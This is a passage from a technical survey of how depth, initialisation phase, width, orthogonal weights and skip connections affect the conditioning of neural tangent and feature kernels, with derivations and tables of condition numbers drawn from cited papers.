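Depth makes the NTK better conditioned but the feature kernel worse conditioned. As depth grows, the features of the two inputs become more alike, so training the last layer alone gets harder. The two inputs' gradients with respect to the earlier layers become less alike, because differences in which neurons are active accumulate along the path to the output. Xiao and colleagues find the same contrast for smooth activations at criticality, where κ for the feature kernel grows at least in proportion to L.

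### Good conditioning without generalisation

A condition number of 1 is ideal for fitting the training set, but it also means that a gradient step on one example has no effect on any other. If this holds for all pairs of distinct inputs, the step has no effect on unseen inputs either.

Xiao and colleagues made this precise using the prediction of an infinitely wide network after unlimited training. For a new input x, the average prediction over random initialisations is

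f(x) = Σᵢⱼ Θ(x, xᵢ) (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ yⱼ.

In the chaotic phase, K⁻¹ is close to the identity divided by a, and every Θ(x, xᵢ) is close to b, so the prediction at x is about b/a times the sum of the labels. If the labels average zero, this term vanishes, and the data-dependent remainder of the prediction decays exponentially with depth. The network fits every training label but predicts zero everywhere else. Xiao and colleagues compare this to a hash function, which assigns unrelated codes to similar inputs.

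At criticality the off-diagonal entries also lose their dependence on the inputs, but the prediction decays only like 1/L. This slow decay may explain why, in earlier experiments, critically initialised convolutional networks with thousands of layers could be trained and still generalised.

They tested the theory on finite convolutional networks without pooling, over a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths, training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with stochastic gradient descent. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell once the depth passed a multiple of −1/log χ₁, as expected from the growth of κ. The ordered-phase networks that did train generalised better than those deep in the chaotic phase.

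Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime* that, away from criticality, the kernel between any two sufficiently different inputs converges exponentially fast to a constant as the depth L grows. At criticality, the kernel divided by L converges to a limit that carries almost no information about the inputs. Its off-diagonal entries are a quarter of the diagonal for ReLU and a third for tanh. The exact rate of convergence to this limit is log(L)/L, slightly slower than Xiao and colleagues estimated.

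The two papers disagree about the ordered phase. Hayou and colleagues infer from the constant kernel that predictions become no better than random guessing. Xiao and colleagues find that the prediction keeps a data-dependent limit, because K⁻¹ magnifies the small remaining differences between kernel entries by as much as depth has reduced them. Xiao and colleagues calculate the prediction itself, so their result is the better guide to what unlimited training would produce. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because the number of training steps needed to use those small differences grows exponentially with depth.

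Hayou and colleagues also compared the infinite-width kernel with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on CIFAR-10. These are the test accuracies for fully connected networks at critical initialisation:

| Layers | Kernel, ReLU | SGD, ReLU | Kernel, tanh | SGD, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.1% | 55.1% | 48.3% | 56.1% |
| 30 | 48.3% | 56.1% | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| 300 | Failed | 30.3% | Failed | 58.3% |

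With ordered initialisation, both the SGD-trained network and the fixed kernel failed at 30 layers, as the kernel theory predicts. But at 300 layers, the critical tanh network trained by SGD had its best result, while the fixed kernel failed completely, so a real network of that depth must be doing something that the infinite-width kernel does not describe.

### When depth is comparable to width

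The results so far take the width to infinity at a fixed depth before increasing the depth. In a finite-width network, each layer adds some randomness to the kernel, and this randomness can build up as the network gets deeper.

In a ReLU network at critical initialisation, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an average over m neurons of 2·max(0, g)², where g is a standard Gaussian variable. Each neuron's term has mean 1 and variance 5, so the layer's factor has a second moment of 1 + 5/m. Over L layers the second moments multiply to (1 + 5/m)^L, or about e^(5L/m).

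Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the diagonal entries of the NTK follow the same law. For a random ReLU network and a single input x,

E[K(x, x)²] / E[K(x, x)]² is of order e^(5L/m),

up to constants that do not depend on depth or width. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/m over the layers replaces L/m. Leaving out the constants, the ratio is 1.05 for 10 layers of width 1,000, but 148 for 100 layers of width 100. When depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, the kernel stays random. The number of parameters per example can then be as large as we like without giving a deterministic kernel.

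The theorem covers one diagonal entry, so it does not bound κ, which changes only if the fluctuations differ between entries.

Hanin and Nica also found that after one training step on a single example, the average relative change in K(x, x), divided by the step size, is of order (L²/(md)) e^(5L/m). When the depth-to-width ratio L/m is small, doubling the depth therefore makes the kernel change about four times as fast. This may be how very deep networks escape the limits of a fixed kernel. Hanin and Nica conjecture that for some range of small but nonzero L/m, the network is stable enough to train and its kernel can still adapt to the data. Earlier work by Hanin and co-authors found that gradient-based training is numerically unstable at larger ratios.

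In fully connected networks, L/m governs the spread of the kernel at criticality and in the chaotic phase, while in the ordered phase the spread stays small at any depth, according to Matveev and colleagues' summary of *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022). This is likely because the gradients from early layers vanish in the ordered phase, so only the last few layers contribute to the kernel, and adding more layers adds little randomness.

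Matveev and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with convolutional and fully connected tanh networks of 2 to 32 layers. They estimated the spread of the diagonal entries from 1,000 random initialisations for each of 16 images. For fully connected networks, the curves for different widths coincided when plotted against L/m, both at criticality and in the chaotic phase. For convolutional networks, with the number of channels as the width, the curves coincided only at criticality.

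They then trained the networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 1/λmax and at most 100,000 steps. The outcome largely matched the infinite-width phases:

- In the ordered phase, the deepest networks of both kinds did not train at all.
- At criticality and in the chaotic phase, every network reached the target training error. The convolutional networks needed fewer steps as they got deeper relative to their width.
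- In the chaotic phase, the test accuracy of fully connected networks dropped to chance. Convolutional networks stayed near 90% except at the largest ratios of depth to width.

A kernel with little spread at initialisation can still change a lot during training. Matveev and colleagues measured the angle between the kernel matrices before and after training, which ignores any change in overall size. This angle generally grew with the ratio of depth to width in all three phases. In ordered convolutional networks with 256 channels, the study's measure of this rotation grew tenfold with depth while the initial spread hardly changed. Ordered networks need longer training, which may account for some of this. The study covers one two-class task with three training runs per configuration, and Matveev and colleagues call it preliminary.

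### The case for orthogonal weights

Critical initialisation preserves trainability at great depth, but in the limit the kernel no longer distinguishes one pair of inputs from another. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, point out an exception when there are no biases and σw = 1/σ′(0), which is 1 for both tanh and sine. In that case χ₁ = 1 and the signal variance q tends to zero, so the limit (N + 2)/2 does not apply, because its derivation assumes a positive q.

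At this point the variance decays like 1/(Al), where A depends on the activation and is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. As the signals shrink towards zero, where the activation is nearly linear, each layer distorts the correlations less than the one before. If the second derivative of the activation is zero at the origin, the total distortion stays finite, and the correlation c of two inputs converges to a value that still depends on the inputs. Otherwise, the limit does not depend on the inputs.

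The NTK then follows from the usual recursion. At layer l the feature kernel is about c/(Al) and the slope kernel is about 1 − 1/l for every pair of inputs, so

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ ≈ c/(Al) + (1 − 1/l) Θ⁽ˡ⁾.

The two changes balance when Θ = c/A. In the limit, the NTK matrix is the matrix of output correlations divided by A, so both have the same condition number.

This keeps information about the data but does not give a small κ. Combette and colleagues find that for inputs of moderate size, the output correlations stay close to the input correlations. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, κ would then be close to the 131 of a linear model, whereas it tends to 2 on the rest of the critical line. With more examples than input dimensions, the matrix of input correlations is singular, so λmin would be close to zero. Here too, better conditioning means losing information about how the inputs are related.

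Orthogonal weights reduce the error caused by finite width. A Gaussian weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. At each layer this changes the correlations by a random amount with a relative variance of order 1/m, and over L layers the errors add up to order √(L/m). An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it adds no such error. The activation still adds some, but it is nearly linear in deep layers, so the total error stays of order 1/√m at any depth. Ignoring constants, a network with width 1,024 and 256 layers has an error of about 50% with Gaussian weights and 3% with orthogonal ones.

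For a network with n outputs, width m and depth L, the kernel between two inputs is an n by n block, which becomes a multiple of the identity in the infinite-width limit. Combette and colleagues derive that, at finite width, the spread of the block's eigenvalues grows with depth like √(nL/m) for Gaussian weights and falls like √(n/(mL)) for orthogonal ones. Measurements on sine networks of width 1,024 with up to 1,024 layers agreed with both rates, except in Gaussian networks whose depth was close to their width. The work builds on *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (Day, Kahn and Roberts, 2023), which Combette and colleagues report showed that orthogonal weights suppress the growth of fluctuations with depth but keep the finite-width corrections that let a network learn features.

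The benefit of orthogonal weights for κ may be small when there is only one output. In single-output networks with 128 layers of width 256, the NTK eigenvalues under Gaussian weights were still close to the infinite-width prediction, even though the correlations had drifted away from it. Combette and colleagues suggest that the NTK averages out some of the noise because it is a sum over all layers. Their measurements were taken at initialisation, so they do not show that orthogonal weights speed up training, and the theory does not cover ReLU.

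### Sinusoidal networks

Networks that represent an image or a physical field as a function of its coordinates often use sine activations. The original initialisation for these networks, called SIREN, puts them in the chaotic phase, while PyTorch's default puts them in the ordered phase. *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik, 2025) derives critical alternatives and measures how the mean eigenvalue of the NTK matrix changes with depth in networks of width 256, using 200 input points.

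With the original recipe, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by about 1.2, and the mean eigenvalue grew exponentially with depth. With the PyTorch default, the factor is 1/3, and the mean eigenvalue fell with depth until it reached a plateau. With a critical scheme that keeps the signal variance at 1, the mean eigenvalue grew in proportion to the depth L.

Their preferred scheme has no biases and lets the signal variance decay to zero. The mean eigenvalue seemed to level off under this scheme instead of growing, which they attributed to the slow decay of the variance at finite depth. A simpler explanation is the 2026 result that the diagonal entries of the kernel converge to 1/A under this scheme, so the mean eigenvalue should level off.

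The mean eigenvalue is a poor guide to training speed, because one large eigenvalue can account for most of the mean. Also, if all eigenvalues grow by the same factor, κ does not change. The mean's exponential growth under the original initialisation therefore does not make deep SIRENs train exponentially faster, although according to Xiao and colleagues' theory, their condition number should improve with depth.

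The image experiments are more informative about the harm chaotic initialisation does. Combette and colleagues trained networks with 10 hidden layers on a 128 by 128 pixel grid, then evaluated them on a 512 by 512 grid. Networks with the original initialisation produced noise between the training pixels, while those with the critical schemes gave cleaner images. Xiao and colleagues saw a more severe version of this on CIFAR-10, where chaotic networks fitted every training image but learned nothing that carried over to new ones.

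## Why does adding an identity path help a linear network?

A skip connection turns a linear layer W into I + αW, where I is the identity matrix and α is the branch scale. Without activation functions, we can calculate exactly how this changes the NTK. A deep linear network can only represent linear maps, so extra layers change how it trains but not what it can represent, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

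### Depth multiplies singular values

Take f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, with k outputs. For each layer l, let P be the product of the layers above it and Q the product of the layers below it. If we change layer l by a small matrix ΔW, the output changes by P ΔW Qx. The kernel between two inputs is therefore a k by k block:

K(x, x′) = Σₗ (Qx · Qx′) PPᵀ

Each layer's term depends on all the other layers, but not on the layer itself.

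A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions. Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means transformed so that they vary equally in all directions. Up to a constant, the eigenvalues of a layer's term are then the squared singular values of P multiplied by those of Q. If every layer halves the same direction, the smallest eigenvalue falls by a factor of about four with each added layer. (A linear network cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than d examples, so κ in this section is the pseudo-condition number, which leaves out the zero eigenvalues.)

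For example, suppose a network has ten identical layers that each keep the first coordinate and halve the second, and we train it on two perpendicular inputs of length one. K has four eigenvalues, one for each pair of an output direction and an input direction: 10, 1.33, 1.33 and 0.00004. The condition number κ is 2¹⁸, or 262,144. If we add the identity, each layer multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 1.5, and κ falls to (2/1.5)¹⁸, or 177. If we also scale the branch by 0.1, the factors are 1.1 and 1.05, and κ is 2.3.

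Other weights give different results:

| Diagonal entries of W | κ, plain | κ, I + W | κ, I + 0.1W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 262,144 | 177 | 2.3 |
| 10 and 5 | 262,144 | 55,000 | 177 |
| 1 and −0.5 | 262,144 | 69 billion | 14 |

Adding the identity makes little difference when the weights are large. When the weights have opposite signs, it can make the conditioning far worse. For example, it changes weights of 1 and −0.5 to 2 and 0.5, which doubles the ratio of their magnitudes. A small branch scale helps in all three cases.

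The same reasoning works for layers that are neither diagonal nor identical. If αW stretches no vector by more than a factor a < 1, then every singular value of I + αW lies between 1 − a and 1 + a. This gives

κ ≤ κ(Σ) · ((1 + a)/(1 − a))^(2(L − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With a = 0.1 and ten layers, the last factor is at most 37. If a = 1/L, it stays below e⁴, or about 55, at any depth.

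### Bounds and measurements

Zhao and colleagues proved a sharper bound for deep linear networks whose hidden layers are wider than both the input and the output. They bounded the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K. The largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the sum of the largest eigenvalues, and the smallest is at least the sum of the smallest, so

κ ≤ κ(Σ) · Σₗ σmax²(P) σmax²(Q) / Σₗ σmin²(P) σmin²(Q),

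where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values. Adding up the layers before dividing matters. In their measurements, taking the worst ratio of any single layer gave a uselessly large bound, whereas this one followed the true value closely. The terms with the worst ratios also have tiny smallest singular values, so they contribute little to the denominator.

The effect of width is easiest to see with one hidden layer. A random Gaussian matrix with many more rows than columns stretches all directions by nearly the same factor. For 784 whitened inputs, ten outputs and standard Kaiming initialisation, the formula gives a bound of about 6.9 at width 1,000, 2.9 at width 10,000 and 1.4 at width 100,000, ignoring small random deviations.

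Zhao and colleagues found that, on whitened MNIST images with the width fixed, κ at initialisation grew roughly with the square of the depth. When they widened the layers in proportion to depth, κ grew more slowly, and it even fell when the ratio of width to depth was large enough. This fits the infinite-width result that depth alone does not change κ in a linear network.

Each layer of the residual networks has the form W + βI, so β multiplies the skip path instead of the branch. With β = 1, the residual networks had a smaller κ than plain ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Over 20 initialisations on MNIST, β = 1 also gave better conditioning than 1/√L or 1/L. This is evidence for small branch scales, because W + βI equals β(I + W/β), so choosing β = 1/L has the same effect on κ as a branch scale of L.

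Their measurements are more convincing than their explanation for the improvement. They argue that adding βI raises every singular value of W by β. That is true for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, but not for randomly initialised layers, as the last row of the table shows. The worst-case bound involving a does not explain the result either, because a large square Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/m has a norm of about 2.

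A more likely reason is that independent random branches partly cancel. On average, a layer I + αW of this kind multiplies the squared length of any vector by 1 + α², so L layers multiply it by (1 + α²)^L, which stays below e if α = 1/√L. Random branches can therefore be much larger than 1/L without making typical signals explode, although this average does not bound the extreme singular values.

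The practical evidence is less direct. The pruning experiment described earlier does not test what skip connections contribute, because every version of the 20-layer residual network kept them. Zhao and colleagues ran similar experiments on a 32-layer residual network, a vision transformer and networks without skip connections, but these also varied the number of weights rather than the skip path. They tracked κ in a three-layer plain linear network for 5,000 passes through 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. κ stayed between 6 and 12, so its initial value was a reasonable guide to the rest of training in this shallow network.

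### No bad stationary points near the identity

The theoretical case for the identity began with Hardt and Ma (2016), in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*. They studied deep linear residual networks with a branch scale of 1 that learn a linear map R from noisy examples. If every branch matrix has norm at most τ < 1, then

‖gradient‖² ≥ 2L(1 − τ)^(2L − 2) λmin(Σ) · (loss − lowest possible loss),

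with the loss defined as half the average squared error. This is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, and it follows from the same lower bound of 1 − τ on each layer's singular values. Inside this region, the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum, provided that the inputs vary in every direction.

*Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) proved that plain linear networks have no bad local minima under the squared loss either, but they can still have bad stationary points. For instance, the two-parameter network f(x) = abx has one at a = b = 0. In the residual parameterisation, zero weights give the identity map and a useful gradient.

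Hardt and Ma also showed that if R has a positive determinant and the network is deep enough, some global minimum has every layer near the identity, with all branch norms below (4π + 3γ)/L, where γ is the largest absolute logarithm of a singular value of R. For a half-turn in the plane, ten layers can each rotate by 18 degrees, which puts each layer only 0.31 from the identity.

Together, the two theorems do not give a useful convergence rate. At the norm that the existence theorem allows, the factor (1 − τ)^(2L − 2) is at most about 10⁻¹¹ in a very deep network. Hardt and Ma did not try to optimise the constants, and the bound is pessimistic for rotations, which preserve lengths and so do not worsen κ. More importantly, the theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent stays inside the region.

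Whether the identity path helps also depends on which matrix we examine. *Demystifying ResNet* (2016) analysed the full Hessian at zero weights and found that its condition number does not depend on depth when each skip connection spans two layers, but tends to explode with depth when each spans one. The NTK gives the reverse ranking. With one-layer skips, all L terms of K are equal at zero weights, so κ equals that of the data at any depth. With two-layer skips, changing one weight matrix has no effect while the other is zero, so K is zero and gradient descent cannot start. A small random perturbation is enough for it to start, but the Hessian's condition number at zero weights does not measure how quickly the errors shrink.

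### Targets with the wrong sign

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied the extreme case in which every layer is a single number. The network is f(x) = w_L ⋯ w₁x, and for one example with x = 1,

K = Σⱼ (product of all weights except wⱼ)².

The product of many standard Gaussian weights is usually tiny. The geometric mean of one weight's absolute value is 0.53, so a product of 50 is typically around 10⁻¹⁴. For losses whose minimum requires a negative output, Shamir proved that gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the depth L, with overwhelming probability. This holds even if the step size grows exponentially with depth, up to a certain rate.

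K is a single number here, so κ is always 1. Training is slow because of the size of K and the way it changes. If K were fixed, a step size of 1/K would fit the example in one step, but moving the weights that far changes K completely.

Starting all the weights near 1 gives K ≈ L, which is ideal if the target is also positive. If the target is −1, the product has to pass through zero, and Shamir proved that gradient descent again takes exponentially many steps. To see why, suppose all the weights equal w. Gradient flow lowers w at a rate of about w^(L − 1), which becomes tiny once w is well below 1. With 10 layers, w takes about 32 units of time to fall from 1 to ½. With 20 layers it takes about 15,000, and with 50 about 6 trillion.

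The weights get stuck because they shrink together. K is 1 when one weight is zero and the other nine are 1, so the product can cross zero easily, but K is only 0.00004 when all ten are ½. Gradient flow lowers every squared weight at the same rate, so the differences between the squares never change. If one weight starts at 0.9 and the other nine at 1, the nine will have fallen to √0.19, or 0.44, when the smallest reaches zero, and K will be 0.0000003. The weights have to start further apart to avoid the slow region.

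The same symmetry causes problems for matrices. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (Bartlett, Helmbold and Long, 2018) analyses linear networks with whitened inputs and layers that all start at the identity. For a symmetric target with eigenvalues between γ and M, where 0 < γ < 1, it proves that gradient descent converges within a number of steps of order (1 + M²)/γ², up to logarithms, if the network is deep enough. Depth barely affects this bound because it raises the curvature and the speed of learning by the same factor. The paper also proves convergence for other targets if the initial loss is below a small constant.

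But if gradient descent starts with every layer at the identity, the number of layers is even, and a symmetric target has a negative eigenvalue −λ, the loss never falls below λ²/2. The layers stay equal and symmetric throughout training, so each eigenvalue of their product is an even power of a real number and cannot be negative. Penalising distance from the identity does not help. The half-turn is one such target. Hardt and Ma's theorem guarantees that a deep enough network has a solution near the identity, but gradient descent does not reach it, because nothing favours rotating clockwise over anticlockwise.

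Random noise can break the tie between layers. Shamir trained networks of two to eight layers, each a 25 by 25 matrix, to represent −I, with 50 runs per setting and a limit of a billion steps. Training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation, which uses no identity, and under an identity start with very small noise, but not under an identity start with noise of variance 1/(25L), which corresponds to a branch scale of 1/√L. A path from near I to −I in 25 dimensions has to pass through a singular matrix, because the determinant changes sign. As in the scalar case, this need not make K singular if only one layer becomes singular at a time. Shamir also found that exponential slowdowns were not particularly common with other objectives.

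### Making a distant target close

Extra width can also avoid the sign problem. In *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, Zou, Long and Gu (2020) placed the residual layers between random input and output matrices that stay fixed during training. The hidden branches start at zero, so the initial conditioning depends only on the data and these matrices. With enough width, gradient descent reaches the best linear fit for any target in a number of steps proportional to κ(Σ) log(1/ε).

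The required width is of order k·r·κ(Σ)², where r is the rank of the data, and does not depend on depth. According to Zou and colleagues, the corresponding theorem for plain linear networks needs a width larger by a factor of order L·κ(Σ). The output matrix's singular values grow with width, so a small change in the hidden layers produces a large change in the output. The layers can therefore reach a target far from the initial map without moving far. If the input and output layers only copy coordinates instead of being random, gradient descent can fail as it does in the narrow network, however wide the hidden layers are.

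These guarantees keep the layers near their starting point. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) uses a different argument that allows the weights to move substantially. It shows that gradient flow on two-layer networks conserves quantities that keep the kernel from degenerating, so training converges exponentially from any initial weights with a positive spectral gap. The extension to deep linear residual networks also assumes that the products of the residual layers stay bounded throughout training, which an identity start does not guarantee.

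## How much do skip connections help a non-linear network?

In a linear network, skip connections with small branches limit how fast κ grows with depth. The best-known theoretical argument that skip connections also help non-linear networks comes from two convergence theorems that Du, Lee and colleagues proved in 2019. The theorems require a width exponential in depth for plain networks, but only polynomial in depth for residual ones.

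### Where the exponential comes from

In a plain network of finite width, a small error in the first layer's kernel, relative to its infinite-width limit, can grow by a constant factor C at every layer. Over L layers the error can grow by a factor of C^L, which is why the theorem for plain networks contains the factor 2^(cL).

The residual network scales each branch by c′/L, where c′ is a constant below 1. The skip path passes the error on unchanged, and the branch adds at most C/L times the error, for some constant C. Over L layers the error therefore grows by a factor of at most (1 + C/L)^L, which is less than e^C at any depth. If C is 2, fifty plain layers can multiply the error by 10¹⁵, but fifty residual layers can multiply it by only about 7. The effect of weight movement during training is limited for the same reason.

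The small branch scale matters as much here as the identity path. With a scale of 1, the factor would be (1 + C)^L, which is worse than the plain network's C^L.

Both theorems assume inputs of length one, bounded labels and a smooth activation such as softplus. As before, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the limiting NTK that comes from the last hidden layer's weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, each step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, provided the width and step size satisfy these conditions, up to constants:

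| | Plain network | Residual network, α = c′/L |
|---|---|---|
| Width: at least the largest of | 2^(cL) times N⁴/λ₀⁴, N² log(LN/δ)/λ₀² and N/δ | N⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁶), N²/(λ₀²L²), N² log(LN/δ)/λ₀² and N/δ |
| Step size η | λ₀/(2^(cL)N²) | λ₀L²/N² |

### The depth hidden in λ₀

At first sight, the residual network seems to need less width as it gets deeper, since two of the terms have powers of L in the denominator. However, λ₀ also depends on L. The gradient with respect to a branch's weights contains the factor c′/L, so the kernel contains its square. If we write λ₀ = μ/L², where μ is the smallest eigenvalue without this factor, the first term becomes

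N⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁶) = N⁴L⁸/(μ⁴L⁶) = N⁴L²/μ⁴.

This agrees with the N⁴L² that Du, Lee and colleagues quote when comparing their result with others. Going from 10 to 100 layers therefore multiplies the required width by 100. The logarithmic term becomes N²L⁴ log(LN/δ)/μ². Ignoring the logarithm, it exceeds the first term only when L is greater than about N/μ, which is more than 1,000 layers for 1,000 examples and μ below 1.

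The number of steps also depends on depth. Since ηλ₀ is of order λ₀²L²/N², or μ²/(N²L²), reducing the loss to a fraction ε takes about (N²L²/μ²) log(1/ε) steps. The paper's comparison gives N² log(1/ε), which omits the factor of L².

The proof may overstate this dependence because it counts only the last hidden layer's contribution to the kernel. The output weights also contribute the feature kernel, which has no factor of 1/L². Du, Lee and colleagues note that counting every layer could improve the rate but would complicate the proof considerably.

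### An upper bound is not a comparison

The two theorems do not show that plain networks need exponential width. Du, Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that careful initialisation may avoid exponential width for activations such as ReLU.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoided this for plain ReLU networks, with bounds polynomial in depth. According to a comparison by Du, Lee and colleagues, those bounds require a width of about N³⁰L³⁰ and about N⁶L² log(1/ε) steps for both plain and residual networks, so skip connections bring no improvement in this analysis.

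Critical initialisation already gives very deep plain networks a bounded κ, so we need the residual network's kernel to see what skip connections could add.

### Branch scale as effective depth

Hayou, Clerico and colleagues (2020), in *Stable ResNet*, study a residual network whose layers compute hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + αWσ(hˡ)/√m. Let P⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ be the feature kernel that a plain layer would produce from F⁽ˡ⁾. The residual network's kernels then follow

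F⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = F⁽ˡ⁾ + α² P⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾ + α² (P⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + D⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ · Θ⁽ˡ⁾).

The expression in brackets is the plain network's recursion, so each residual layer keeps the old kernel and adds α² times what a plain layer would have computed. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) gives the same formula for α = 1.

For ReLU with a weight variance of 2 and no biases, each layer multiplies the diagonal of F by 1 + α². After dividing by this growth, the correlation c between two inputs follows

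c⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − s) c⁽ˡ⁾ + s R(c⁽ˡ⁾), with s = α²/(1 + α²),

where R is the plain network's correlation map. A residual layer therefore moves the correlation only a fraction s as far as a plain layer does, and the same fraction appears in the recursion for the NTK. As a rough rule, L residual layers behave like sL plain ones. That is L/2 layers for α = 1, about one layer for α = 1/√L, and only 1/L of a layer for α = 1/L.

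These are the condition numbers that the recursion gives for two inputs 10 degrees apart, if we train the first layer as well as the residual ones:

| Network | NTK, 10 layers | NTK, 100 layers | NTK, limit | Feature kernel, 10 layers | Feature kernel, 100 layers | Feature kernel, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.67 | 179 | About 1,100 | Infinite |
| Residual, α = 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 1.67 | 154 | About 490 | Infinite |
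| Residual, α = 1/√L | 41 | 36 | 36 | 135 | 135 | 136 |
| Residual, α = 1/L | 100 | 126 | 131 | 131 | 131 | 131 |

At equal depth, every residual NTK here is worse conditioned than the plain one, because depth improves the conditioning of a critical ReLU network's NTK and skip connections weaken this effect. Depth worsens the conditioning of the feature kernel, so skip connections help there. For two inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the normalised feature kernel is 1 − c. At 100 layers, it is 0.0019 in the plain network, 0.0041 with α = 1 and 0.0147 with α = 1/√L.

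With a constant branch scale, the κ of the NTK has the same limit as in a plain network for any number of examples N. The effective depth sl replaces l in the plain network's recursion, so the off-diagonal entries still tend to a quarter of the diagonal ones, and κ tends to (N + 3)/3.

### Does the residual kernel stay informative?

When a very deep plain network has a low κ, its kernel no longer distinguishes one pair of inputs from another. Huang, Tao and colleagues proved in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (2020) that a small branch scale prevents this. Each block in their network contains two weight matrices with a ReLU between them. They train only the blocks and leave the first and last layers at their random initial values. With α = 1/L, the normalised NTK converges to the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, and the difference shrinks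 like 1/L.

For two inputs of length one with an inner product of −0.5, 0 or 0.5, this limiting kernel is −0.03, 0.16 or 0.47 respectively. The plain network's normalised kernel tends to 0.25 in all three cases.

The experiments compared the kernels on two-class problems, zeros against eights from MNIST and aeroplanes against ships from CIFAR-10, with 200 or 2,000 training images and up to 2,000 layers. All the kernels fitted the training images perfectly at every depth. On new images, the accuracy of the residual kernels hardly depended on depth. The plain kernel's accuracy fell with depth, and with 200 training images it was close to chance at 1,000 layers.

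These results concern generalisation, not trainability. The plain kernel fails on new images, but it is better conditioned than the two-layer kernel. For inputs 10 degrees apart, its κ tends to 1.67, compared with 46 for the two-layer kernel.

### What happens when the last layer trains

Huang and colleagues froze the first and last layers for simplicity and expected their theory to extend to training all the parameters. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* that Huang and colleagues' conclusion does not carry over. If the last layer is trained too, and α = L^(−γ) with 0.5 < γ ≤ 1, the normalised NTK of a fully connected residual network converges to the inner product x·x′, which is the kernel of a linear model.

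The sizes of the contributions explain the difference. With such small branches, the features barely change from layer to layer, so the last layer contributes about x·x′, which is of order 1. All the blocks together contribute a term of order Lα², which is 1/L when α = 1/L. Freezing the last layer removes the large term, and normalising then enlarges the small one. (Training the first layer also adds a term close to x·x′, which is why the last row of the earlier table tends to the linear model's 131.)

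For α = 1/L, this collapse also affects training speed. When N is greater than d, the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ is singular, so some error patterns shrink only through the blocks' contribution. λmin then falls like 1/L while λmax stays bounded away from zero, so κ eventually grows in proportion to depth. Raising the blocks' learning rate by a factor of L would correct this, as separate learning rates do when the layers of a plain network have different scales.

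The limit is even less useful for convolutional networks, because the limiting kernel depends on only one pixel of each image when the network computes a separate output for each pixel. Freezing the last layer gives a two-layer convolutional kernel instead, which can also represent only a narrow set of functions. Barzilai and colleagues therefore prefer α = 1 for these networks. Their theorem does not cover α = 1/√L, where the blocks' contribution stays of order 1 at any depth.

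### Condition numbers for the feature kernel

Barzilai and colleagues also compared condition numbers with and without skip connections, and say they were the first to do so. Their result covers the feature kernel of convolutional networks with α = 1 and a fully connected last layer.

For any kernel matrix with ones on the diagonal and a non-negative average off-diagonal entry b, they proved that the formula for equal off-diagonal entries, 1 + Nb/(1 − b), is a lower bound on κ. If the off-diagonal entries are nearly equal, a similar formula gives an upper bound. As depth grows, the entries become equal and b tends to 1, so κ goes to infinity with or without skip connections. But b approaches 1 more slowly in the residual network, so its lower bound is smaller at every depth beyond a certain point, about two layers in practice. In their plots for 100 examples, the measured condition numbers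 stayed close to these lower bounds.

We can use the fully connected version of the recursion to estimate how much skip connections help. In a deep plain network, 1 − c is about 44/L² whatever the inputs, while in a residual network with α = 1 it is about 178/L². Skip connections in effect halve the depth, so κ is about four times smaller. For 100 perpendicular inputs and 100 layers, κ is about 28,000 without skip connections and 7,600 with them.

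Both numbers apply when only the last layer is trained. When all the layers are trained, the relevant kernel is the NTK, and its κ for 100 examples tends to about 34 in both networks. Barzilai and colleagues infer from the feature kernel that gradient descent should be faster with skip connections, and suggest that this may partly explain why residual networks do better than standard convolutional ones. But they do not bound κ for the NTK, which is the kernel considered in the studies they cite to link conditioning to training speed.

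### The same decay, with different constants

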